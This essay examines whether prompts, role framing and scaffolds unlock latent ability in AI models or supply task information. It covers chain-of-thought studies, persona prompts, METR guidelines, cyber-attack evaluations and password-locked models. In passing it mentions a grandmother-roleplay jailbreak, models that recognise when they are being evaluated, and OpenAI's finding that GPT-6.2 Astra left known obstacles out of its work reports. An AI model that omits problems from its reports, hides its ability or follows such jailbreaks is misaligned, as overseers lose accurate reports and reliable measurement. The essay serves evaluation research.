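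In the task that tests rules with exceptions, the solver goes through a list of ten vehicles repeatedly, guessing which of two groups each belongs to and getting feedback. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten, but each vehicle can be identified by its licence plate. People who try to explain the groups tend to look for a general rule, so they take longer to learn the exceptions. GPT-4o had the same problem with chain-of-thought. It still averaged about eight out of ten after 15 rounds, whereas with direct answers it reached a perfect score in two or three. When a prompt explicitly told models to match licence plates, they did as well with reasoning as with direct answers, which shows that they could do the task while reasoning but by default reasoned about the wrong thing.

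On the other three tasks, chain-of-thought did no consistent harm, and Liu and colleagues explain each case by a difference between people and models.

- The logic task asks whether two statements can both be true. People who first had to explain how they could both hold became worse at spotting a contradiction. The original researchers had deliberately recruited people with no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B gained a lot from reasoning, but Claude 3 Opus and, on two of the three sets, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost a few points.
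- In the cup task, the solver judges how much water an empty cup needs so that it would spill at the same angle as another cup. People do this better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience of tilting cups to draw on, and none of them changed significantly.
- In the apartment task, people saw 48 statements about four apartments for four seconds each and then chose one. They chose worse after deliberating than after a distraction, perhaps because they could not remember enough. The models had 320 statements in front of them throughout and could add up the good and bad points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10 to 14 points. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse, mostly because it often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

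Liu and colleagues then checked whether choosing tasks on which thinking makes people perform worse had found more chain-of-thought failures than chance would. They had 50 differences in performance between chain-of-thought and direct answers, one for each combination of model and task. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 such differences that Sprague and colleagues had measured on other tasks. No sample had a larger average drop in performance with chain-of-thought, and only 11 had at least as many drops.

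This shows convincingly that chain-of-thought has worse effects on the six tasks than on ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker evidence that the effect of deliberation on people explains the difference. Many of the benchmarks are standard tests of reasoning, where harm from reasoning would be surprising. Psychology tasks on which thinking helps people would have made a better comparison. The 50 differences also come from only six tasks, and the models date from 2024. Still, the way deliberation affects people seems to predict how it affects models better than chance, and the prediction tends to fail where people and models differ in memory, training or senses.

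The human test needs more than this, because it classifies the help an intervention gives by how people respond to it. On the logic task, reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by about 41 points but made people do worse, so the request to reason would count as unlocking, which is correct because the request contains no logic. But people trained in logic would probably improve when they reasoned the problem through, and if they were the participants, the same request would count as information. The apartment task has the same problem. If people could keep all the statements in front of them, as the models did, they would probably also choose better after adding up the points. Giving people the same advantages as the model would therefore make the comparison fairer but lead to the wrong classification.

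## Role framing: telling the model who it is

A student who reads "You are a physicist" before an exam learns no physics from it. The sentence also carries no information about the answers, as long as the tester chose it without looking at them. Role framing should therefore be the easiest case for the human test, because people should gain nothing from it and any gain by a model should count as unlocking.

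That reasoning assumes that roles raise models' scores, that they don't help people, and that the prompt contains only a role. Each assumption is false in at least some cases.

### Why a role might work

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a language model is trained to predict the next token of text by many different authors. The model estimates how probable each next token is given the text so far, so adding a role to that text changes the estimates. If the prompt mentions an ornithologist, the likely continuation is something an ornithologist would write.

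Suppose 30% of the people who write about a subject are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and the rest are amateurs, who are right half the time. A model that imitates this mixture will be right 62% of the time (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 50%). If the word "expert" in the prompt shifts the mixture it imitates to 80% experts, accuracy rises to 82%, although the prompt adds no information about the subject.

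On this account, the role gives the model information only about who is supposed to be writing, much like the cue Chinchilla got from two correct sentences in Lampinen's grammar experiment. Roles should therefore matter less for models trained to give good answers by default, and asking a model to play someone who knows little should lower its score.

### The first studies

Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna-13B, a small open model, answer MMLU questions in the form "If you were a {persona}, which answer would you choose?" It did best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring one, and worst as an expert in an unrelated field. In another experiment, ChatGPT described types of car, and a second model used the descriptions to sort photographs. Accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

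These results show that a role can hide ability. They are weaker evidence that a role can reveal it, because they mostly compare one persona with another. Even the "neutral" personas included an average student and an average person, which might do worse than the model with no persona.

*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts that assign the model a role with prompts that don't. It tested a version of GPT-3.5 on AQuA, a set of 254 algebra problems with five answer options each.

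| Role | Accuracy on AQuA |
|---|---|
| **Maths teacher** | 63.8% |
| **Mathematician** | 60.2% |
| **Police officer** | 59.8% |
| **Farmer** | 59.8% |
| **Doctor** | 56.3% |
| **Writer** | 55.5% |
| **No role** | 53.5% |
| **Careless student** | 51.6% |
| **Beginner at maths** | 45.3% |

The farmer got one fewer question right than the mathematician, so most of the gain can't come from imitating someone who knows algebra. Kong and colleagues suggest that playing a role leads the model to reason step by step. If so, the role works the same way as "Let's think step by step". The two lowest scores fit the idea that a model plays the role it is given, and people told to act as careless students would presumably also get more questions wrong.

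The winning prompt also contained much more than a role. With only "you are a math teacher" and a request to answer, the model scored 57.1%, nine questions more than with no role, which could easily be chance. The rest of the gain appeared when the researchers called the teacher excellent, cast the user as a student, and added a pre-written reply in which the model enthusiastically accepted the role.

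The same method raised accuracy on the last-letter puzzles from 23.8% to 84.2%. The role was a teacher whose students were learning to join the last letters of words, and the ready-made reply restated the task. When the researchers replaced that reply with generic offers of help, some of them longer, accuracy fell to between 69.4% and 75.6%. They attribute the difference to deeper immersion in the role. But the original reply also repeated the rule, and Greenblatt's experiments show that repeating a problem can by itself help a model.

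### Larger tests of accuracy

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested nine open models on 2,410 MMLU questions with each of 162 roles, from lawyer to mother. No role significantly improved accuracy compared with giving no role, and some reduced it. Accuracy was only about 0.4 percentage points higher when the role matched the subject of the question than when it didn't.

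Zheng and colleagues also looked up which role had worked best for each question. Choosing roles this way raised accuracy a lot, but the gain doesn't show that the right role unlocks hidden knowledge, because the choice depends on the answers, as it does when keeping the best of 1,024 prompts. Even if roles only changed the model's guesses at random, at least one of the 162 would nearly always produce the right answer. When the researchers tried to pick the role without seeing the answers, most of their methods did little better than picking at random.

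Roles have some effect beyond that of rewording a prompt. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) found that answers varied more across 162 personas than across 30 control paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert roles usually helped or made no difference, but irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour frequently lowered scores, even in the largest models tested. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports drops of up to 19% when GPT-4o-mini worked as an agent under personas that specified a race.

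In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested small open models. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a role of a few words and 66.3% with a long description. But for two models that had learned to reason from a stronger model's output, nearly any role improved answers on reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it fitted the question, so for these models a role seems to act more as a trigger than as a description.

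The main recent evidence for roles comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026). Khan, Nguyen and colleagues tested 20 models with an expert role and a request to think step by step, and report gains of up to 44 points. Gemma 3 12B, for instance, scored 23.2% on AQuA with the step-by-step request alone and 67.3% when a role was added.

The lower AQuA score is probably due to the marking, which took the first letter or number in a reply that fitted the answer format. A model that reasoned before answering could lose the mark for a correct answer. Random guessing on AQuA gives 20%, so taken at face value the score implies that the model could do almost no algebra, yet without any role it solved 86% of the word problems in GSM8K. On a science quiz, the same model fell from 85.4% to 32.8% when the researchers added only the step-by-step line,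 which also looks more like a marking problem than a loss of knowledge. Some of the gain from roles therefore probably comes from a change in how replies begin.

Results were mixed for models with sensible baselines. Compared with the step-by-step line alone, the role raised GPT-4o's score by about 9 points on AQuA but lowered it slightly on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 mini gained about a point on each. None of these models is recent, and nobody seems to have shown that a role alone gives a large, reliable gain in accuracy on a current model. In most cases, then, the human test stops at its third step because there is no gain to classify.

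### Style and willingness

Giving a model a role changes its writing style more reliably than its accuracy. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini and had another model score the answers out of five. When a selection system picked a suitable expert role for each question, the depth score rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the clarity score fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The accuracy score barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers also became longer, with more caveats and technical terms.

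The role would seem to have unlocked expertise if a tester marked only for depth, but to have done harm if the tester marked for clarity. Tasks with strict requirements leave less room for such effects. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that personality prompts changed how agents talked to each other, but the quality of their code stayed close to the baseline.

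A role can also change whether a model attempts a task. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, giving a model the role of a safety monitor raised its refusal rate on harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Kong and colleagues mention a trick with the opposite effect, in which users got forbidden answers by asking a model to play their late grandmother. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) gave models coding tasks along with the life story of a research librarian that didn't mention programming. If a model in that role declines to write code, its score falls even though its skill hasn't changed.

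The human test works well when a prompt makes a model more willing to answer. Telling a chemist that she is someone's grandmother would not improve her chemistry, so a model's gain from the same prompt counts as unlocking. That classification is correct, as it was when AISI switched off a model's cyber safeguards.

### Do roles help people?

Psychologists once had evidence that thinking about an expert makes people more knowledgeable. In 1998, Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people who spent a few minutes imagining a typical professor did 13% better on trivia questions than people who imagined football hooligans. The researchers thought the stereotype might lead people to concentrate harder or use better strategies.

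If that were true, the human test would give a false positive on its easiest case. But the finding did not replicate in a 2018 study by Michael O'Donnell and colleagues, which used a procedure based on the original researchers' follow-up work. Across 23 laboratories and 4,493 participants, the professor group's advantage was 0.14 percentage points, effectively zero.

This supports the assumption that a bare role doesn't improve people's performance, at least on factual questions. But imagining a professor is different from being told that you are one, as in role framing. Trying harder also helps little with trivia.

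Roles do help people when they settle who is responsible for something. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like a seizure through an intercom. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Explicitly giving someone the job has a similar effect. In a 1975 study by Thomas Moriarty, a man on a beach left his radio unattended and an accomplice stole it. About 95% of the neighbours he had asked to watch his things tried to stop the thief, compared with 20% of those he had only made small talk with.

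### Naming a safety lead

AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose which requirement to miss.

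Averaged over five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The researchers then had the manager name one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The share of cases caught rose by 26 points, and by 79 points with Claude Mythos Preview. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, as one might expect from the bystander experiments.

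On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, naming a lead added 1.5 points on average, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The teams had a smaller gap to close on this task, about 12 points.

The sepsis score partly measures priorities, because a program can catch every case by treating everybody. It also depends on whether anyone checks the finished program. Teams with a safety lead more often ran the whole program on real data, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. These habits statistically account for about three quarters of the benefit of having a safety lead, but the researchers only observed them, so they can't be sure the habits caused the benefit.

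The agents evidently had the ability, since a single agent on the same model did much better without a lead. But putting someone in charge helps people too, so the human test would classify the role as information. The role does contain information about who should check the whole system and what she may change, but not about which patients have sepsis.

### Taking a role prompt apart

Role prompts tend to accumulate instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote three versions of the prompt that made every coder responsible for safety. In the least detailed, they told the agent to test the whole system. In the next, they added that it should use real data, and in the most detailed, they gave the exact command to type. A programmer could use that command whatever her job title. Hu and colleagues' descriptions also grew, from "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph with warnings about sign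 errors and other common mistakes.

Suppose a test asks whether each of 200 short proofs is valid, and the tester writes a five-sentence role for the model. The table shows what each sentence would do for a competent mathematician.

| Sentence | What it adds | Her likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| **"You are a mathematician."** | A bare role | None |
| **"You are marking first-year homework."** | The audience, and so how much detail a proof needs | Some, on borderline proofs |
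| **"You reject any proof with an unjustified step, even if its conclusion is true."** | The standard of proof | Large, if she would have been more lenient |
| **"You first check for division by something that could be zero."** | A step that experts follow | Some, if she might have forgotten it |
| **"You never miss an error."** | Encouragement | Some, if she was being careless |

The third sentence is task information in the form of a character trait. If 40 of the 200 proofs reach a true conclusion but skip a justification, a lenient marker gets all 40 wrong. Telling her which of two standards applies gives her one bit of information and can raise her score by 20 percentage points. A model that makes the same mistake could gain just as much without getting any better at reading proofs.

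Why the tester wrote the fourth sentence also matters. Checking for division by zero is ordinary good practice, but if the tester added the sentence after noticing that half the faulty proofs in the test contain this error, it leaks information about the answers.

The last sentence could cause a false positive, as any reminder to concentrate can. It might also lead a model to report errors in valid proofs, just as small models reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after it had been repaired. The tester should therefore give separate scores for valid and invalid proofs.

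To measure what the role contributes, the tester can delete only the first sentence, then restore it with "farmer" in place of "mathematician". If all three versions score about the same, the gain came from the instructions. The human test also needs to present each sentence separately, because people who improve with the whole prompt may be using only the standard of proof.

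## Scaffolding: tools, hints, feedback and retries

A scaffold usually combines several kinds of help, so, as with a long role prompt, an evaluator has to apply the human test to each part separately. Suppose a model has to find out why a company's sales report shows the wrong total for March. The table lists parts the scaffold might include and whether each would help a competent analyst do the same job.

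| Part of the scaffold | What it adds | Does the analyst gain? |
|---|---|---|
| **Command line** | A way to open files and run programs | Yes |
| **Calculator** | Arithmetic | Yes |
| **Blank notes file** | A place to keep findings | Yes, on a long job |
| **More time** | More steps of work | Yes |
| **Retries** | More chances to succeed | Yes |
| **Automatic check of the total** | Up to one bit per attempt | Yes |
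| **List of the right subtasks** | Most of the route to the error | Yes |
| **"Look at the refunds"** | The place where the error is | Yes |

Every part of the scaffold helps the analyst, so all of it counts as information under the human test. An evaluator who discounted the model's gains for that reason would treat a blank notes file the same as a hint that gives away the error.

### Tools, notes and retries

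A blank notes file, like scratch paper, keeps the model from losing what it has found but adds no information about the error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature of this kind in Codex, the company's coding agent. Earlier models summarised their work when a long job exceeded the amount of text they could read at once, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the earlier record, so any gain comes from material it had already seen.

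Notes kept from one attempt to the next can give the model information. For example, "the total was still wrong after removing refunds" gives it the result of an earlier check. A tester who wants to know what the model can do on a first attempt should delete the notes between attempts.

The command line gives the model access to the company's files, but those files are part of the question. Neither the model nor the analyst could start without them, so a test that withholds them measures very little. A web browser is riskier because it may lead to a published solution. A calculator does part of the work, so the tester should credit the score to the model and the calculator together. More time also adds no information, for the same reasons as AISI's larger token budget.

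Retries can raise a score even if the model learns nothing between attempts. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's success rate on it was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 55.9% to 68.7%.

Sol's figures suggest that retries did not make up for missing ability. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol and its attempts had been independent, four attempts would have solved about 96% of them ($1 - 0.441^4$). The actual result was much lower, which means Sol kept failing on many of the same tasks.

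Anyone who relies on a score "within four attempts" also assumes that somebody can recognise the right attempt. Picking one of four takes up to two bits of information, which a user who doesn't know the answer may be unable to supply. This matters less if users can check each attempt, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

### What a pass-or-fail reply gives away

A reply of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, but repeated replies can reveal the whole answer. Suppose a model that knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 100 four-option questions, and an automatic checker tells it after each attempt whether it was right. With one try per question it gets 25 right on average, with two tries 50, and with three tries 75. After three failures only one option is left, so a fourth try brings its score to 100.

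The replies supply exactly the two bits that the model lacked on each question. The first reply carries 0.81 bits on average, slightly less than one because "fail" is more likely than "pass". The model needs a second reply three quarters of the time, and that reply carries 0.92 bits. Half the time it needs a third, which carries one full bit:

$$0.81 + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.92) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) \approx 2 \text{ bits}$$

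The same checker reveals very little when there are many possible answers. If the answer is a six-digit code, each failure rules out one code in a million, and a guesser would need about half a million tries on average. If a model writes a program of several hundred lines that passes a hidden test on the sixth try, the five failures gave it at most five bits of information. Those bits may have helped the model choose among a few programs it could already write, but they cannot have contained the information needed to write one.

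People would gain from a checker that reveals every answer and from one that reveals almost nothing, so the human test doesn't distinguish between them. An evaluator can improve on the test by limiting the number of tries and reporting the score after each one. The wording of the checker's replies also matters, because a reply such as "Fail: expected 408, got 398" gives away the whole answer.

Where the checker gets its answers also matters. A checker that compares each attempt with an answer key gives the model information that a user would not have. If the checker only runs the model's program and reports that it crashed, the model could in principle have worked that out by reading the code. Some tasks provide feedback in real life. For example, anyone who tries to open a lock finds out at once whether it worked. Removing that feedback would make the test less realistic.

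### How METR sorts failures

Evaluators of AI agents have had to decide which kinds of help are fair. METR published guidelines for this in 2024, in a collection it labelled version 0.1 and a "beta". Under these guidelines, the evaluator first improves the agent on a set of practice tasks, then runs it on separate test tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds.

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
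- Real failures have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea, for instance, or lose track of its goal.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and does harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes elsewhere.

The evaluator corrects every spurious failure, even on the test tasks, by fixing the problem and running the task again, repairing the run and letting it continue, or counting it as a success. For real failures, the evaluator makes a serious effort to improve the agent on the practice tasks, but doesn't correct any that still occur on the test tasks. For failures classed as tradeoffs, the evaluator may either correct them like spurious failures or work on the most important ones on the practice tasks and accept the test result.

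METR's guidelines use a human differently, to help identify spurious failures caused by the model's disposition, meaning its habits and assumptions rather than its skill. An attentive person who can follow complicated instructions should be able to notice and correct such a failure without expertise in the field or special knowledge of the task. The failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction, as when a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are.

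In the human test, the imagined person receives the help, whereas METR imagines a person who gives it. METR's version has an important advantage, because people can't pass on facts they don't have. Someone who knows nothing about accounting can tell an agent that it has stopped too early, but not which refunds the company entered twice. Filan's Ancient Greek challenge used the same safeguard by barring people who knew the language. The safeguard fails if the helper can see the answer key or the score, because then even a layperson who says "try again" is telling the agent that its answer was wrong.

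METR makes a similar distinction for missing knowledge. If a model fails because it lacks a few facts that would be useful on any task, such as today's date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because the evaluator could put the same text in every prompt. If it fails because it needs a fact or hint that applies only to a particular task, the failure is real. In the sales example, "compare the report with the original records" could go in the prompt for every task of this type, but "look at the refunds" could not.

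This line doesn't separate information from latent ability. METR allows evaluators to give the model today's date because any serious user could easily supply it, but the date is information, and a person who had lost track of it would also benefit from hearing it. The guidelines are meant to measure what a model could do after moderate further work by its users or developers. In its example protocol for tests of dangerous abilities, METR asks whether "another team" could "rapidly and predictably improve model performance on the test set tasks". Someone evaluating risk may care more about whether others could easily improve the model's performance than about where the improvement came from.

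Sorting failures takes judgment, and mistakes affect the score. METR warns that treating real failures as spurious may lead to an overestimate, and that easily fixable weaknesses may go unnoticed if they don't show up as specific failures. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and the evaluator calls 10 of its 40 failures spurious. Counting those 10 as successes gives a score of 70, but if the repaired agent would have passed only six of them, the right score is 66.

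Rerunning only the failed tasks biases the score upward. An agent that succeeds half the time on each task will pass about 50 of 100, and if the evaluator reruns all the failures, about 25 more will pass by luck. Rerunning some of the successes too would show how much of the improvement came from the repair.

METR described these recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the three kinds of failure were distinct. Its time-horizon study a year later relied more on a standard set-up, in which nearly all the models used the same simple scaffold and could run Python and command-line programs. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, though it may suit some better than others.

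### Measuring how much help a model needs

A tester can measure how much help a model needs instead of deciding whether the help is fair. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.0 models long computer tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server. When an agent could not finish alone, an expert could help by choosing among several actions the agent proposed, and the researchers measured this help in bits.

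Choosing one of eight proposals takes three bits ($\log_2 8$). If the expert has to choose at three points, the agent needs nine bits of help. An agent that picked at random among its own proposals would make the same choices about once in 512 attempts ($2^9 = 512$). The number of bits therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone, even if it never succeeds in 50 test runs. It also distinguishes an agent that needs help once from one that needs an expert to direct every step.

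The estimate can be much too low. Suppose four of the eight proposals would have worked at each point. A random choice would then work half the time, so the agent would succeed in one attempt out of eight, not one in 512. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the method's estimates with measured success rates and found that it severely underestimated them on every task they tried. The number of bits an expert supplies is therefore an upper limit on what the agent needed.

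Another approach is to score the same task with and without a list of subtasks. If each of five subtasks has eight plausible options, the right list carries 15 bits. A scaffold that only tells the model to make a plan carries none of those bits, because the model has to find the subtasks itself. People would benefit from the list and probably from the reminder to plan, so both would count as information under the human test.

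*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) tested agents on 40 tasks from security competitions, both with and without a list of subtasks, written as questions that led towards the solution. GPT-4o solved five tasks without the questions and seven with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. Even the right subtasks, which would surely help many people, did little for these models, so a list of subtasks can contain a lot of information that a model is unable to use.

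A tester can also keep the list of steps from the model and count how many it completes. The count distinguishes a model that stops halfway from one that can't begin. The AI Security Institute does this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

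The 2024 Cybench scores are out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit software weaknesses that people have already found. Like Fort's test of small models, it doesn't test whether the model can find them. Because models might have read about older weaknesses in training, OpenAI also built a version from weaknesses discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer weaknesses may have been harder to exploit, so we can't tell from the drop how much Astra had remembered. But keeping hints out of the scaffold isn't enough if the model has already read the answers in training.

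### Giving people and agents the same help

Some researchers give humans and AI models the same help, so they don't have to classify it as information or as a way to unlock existing ability. Wijk, Lin and colleagues (2024) at METR did this in *RE-Bench*, which has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. Human experts and AI agents worked in the same computing environments. The 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

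Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts with the best one kept, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, so these results don't show who would win today. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of the company's released models to do so.

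In an equal-budget comparison, the person has the same command line and files as the agent, so the agent's high score can't be explained by better tools. But the comparison doesn't show where the agent's ability came from. If a calculator raises both scores by 20 points, their ranking stays the same whether or not the agent could have done the arithmetic alone.

An equal budget is also hard to define, because an agent can read and write far more than a person in two hours. METR sets the budget in money and recommends allowing the model at least twice what the human labour would cost. For a task that takes an expert 10 hours at $60 an hour, the model would get at least $1,200 of computing.

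ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the solver must find its way through unfamiliar environments, compares people and models by the number of actions they take. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Counting actions removes the advantage of acting quickly, but doesn't limit how much the model can think before it acts.

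The scaffold makes it harder to compare models on the same test. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold with two settings changed to match real use more closely, and says the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. General changes like these are fair by METR's standard. But OpenAI mentions them only for Astra, so some of the 92-point difference between Astra and Sol may come from the settings. Running Sol with the same settings would show how much.

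### A head start in a security test

A scaffold can also help a model by accident. In December 2026, AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra and two other OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and AISI had not deliberately planted a way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. But a set-up error had given the model more access at the start than AISI intended.

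The main effect of the error was to remove part of the job, as Fort did when he gave small models only the faulty function. The human test would wrongly classify the error as information, because a human security tester would also get further with extra access. Access to part of a network may help someone find its weaknesses, but it is different from knowing where they are.

Some starting access is normal in these tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its simulated networks begin at the point where an attacker has already got in, so the score measures what the attacker can do from there. An accidental head start also changes what the score measures, but AISI chose its starting point and can state what that leaves out.

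The model completed the rest of the attack in all 12 attempts, so we can still be 95% confident that its success rate from that starting point is at least 78% ($0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$). The runs don't measure how often it could do the part that the error let it skip. If it could do that part only half the time, its overall success rate might be about 50%.

A weaker model's results can help show how much the extra access mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy. If the error affected its runs too, the extra access was not enough by itself, and GPT-6.2 Astra must have contributed something that Sol lacked. Measuring the error's effect directly requires correcting it and repeating the test.

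Network defenders can't always wait for that. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. This is reasonable even if the head start mattered, because real attackers sometimes begin with stolen access. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Those two conditions probably affect the practical risk more than the head start does.

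### Instructions that apply to every task

Some scaffolds include standing instructions, which the model gets for every task. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, it used a message similar to one in Codex to instruct the model to reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI says it did not optimise the prompt for the test.

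Such a message contains nothing about any particular problem. But if the graders mark down untidy code and the model didn't know that, the message can still be task information, like the standard of proof in the mathematician's role prompt. Astra scored 53.3% on the main version of the test and Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so even a small gain from the message could affect the ranking.

A November 2026 case concerns honesty in reporting more than skill. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller companion, Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. For example, an agent might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

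The agent already knows about the missing file, so an instruction to report obstacles gives it no new information about the file. A conscientious employee would mention the problem anyway, so the instruction wouldn't improve their report, and the human test would classify it as unlocking. That is right if the model knew such problems mattered and left them out by habit. But if the model thought a report should only list results, the instruction gave it information about what to include. A new employee might need the same instruction, and a test that used that employee for comparison would classify it as information.

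Under METR's guidelines, the omissions would probably count as a spurious failure of disposition, because the failure recurs in the same direction and a person with no technical knowledge could write the correction. It would then make sense to count only the corrected score in a test of ability, but the uncorrected rate also matters in a test of honesty because people may use the model without the instruction. For example, if a model left out obstacles in 20% of its reports without the instruction and 5% with it, a company that built its own scaffold and forgot the instruction would get the 20% rate.

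An instruction added only for a test can also give away what the test is about. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and a sudden reminder to report obstacles might reveal to such a model that the evaluator is looking for omissions. An instruction also present in ordinary use gives no such clue. The tester should also include some tasks without obstacles, because otherwise a model that has learned to mention a problem in every report would appear perfectly honest.

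## Ways to tell unlocking from teaching without a human

To check a method for finding latent ability, researchers must already know what the model can do, and they rarely know this about an ordinary model. Password-locked models solve this problem because the researchers hid the ability themselves. Some methods measure how much information a model has to take in before its score rises. The less it needs, the more likely it already had the ability.

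### Models with a hidden ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For programming problems, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The score with the password shows how much ability the model has, though a tester who doesn't know the password would see only the lower score.

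They also define a model as possessing an ability if it shows that ability under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the ability. For translating single French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French dictionary is not. The human test gives the same result, since a person who knows no French would gain from the dictionary but not from the request. It also correctly classifies the password as unlocking.

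The human test is less reliable for solved problems. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on correct solutions, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programs, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a model has less to learn from one letter. A student might well learn a method from a solved problem, so the solution would count as information under the human test, even though the researchers know that the model already had the ability. The same error would occur if a tester recovered the ability by putting solved examples in the prompt.

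These experiments suggest two checks that don't need a human. One is to train the model on one subject and test it on another. When the researchers had locked a model on both mathematics and programming, training it on solutions from one subject usually restored both. Solutions to mathematics problems contain very little about programming, so most of the gain in programming must have come from ability the model already had. A lack of transfer is weaker evidence that the ability was missing, because training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others.

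The other check is to train the model on answers from a teacher that is worse than the model might be. Locked models trained on Llama 7B's often incorrect answers scored higher than Llama 7B itself, though usually below their own full ability. They can't have copied the extra skill from Llama 7B, because Llama 7B didn't have it.

If no good solutions exist, a tester can use reinforcement learning instead. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it worked poorly on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct attempt to reward. So a model can have an ability that training fails to recover.

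### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

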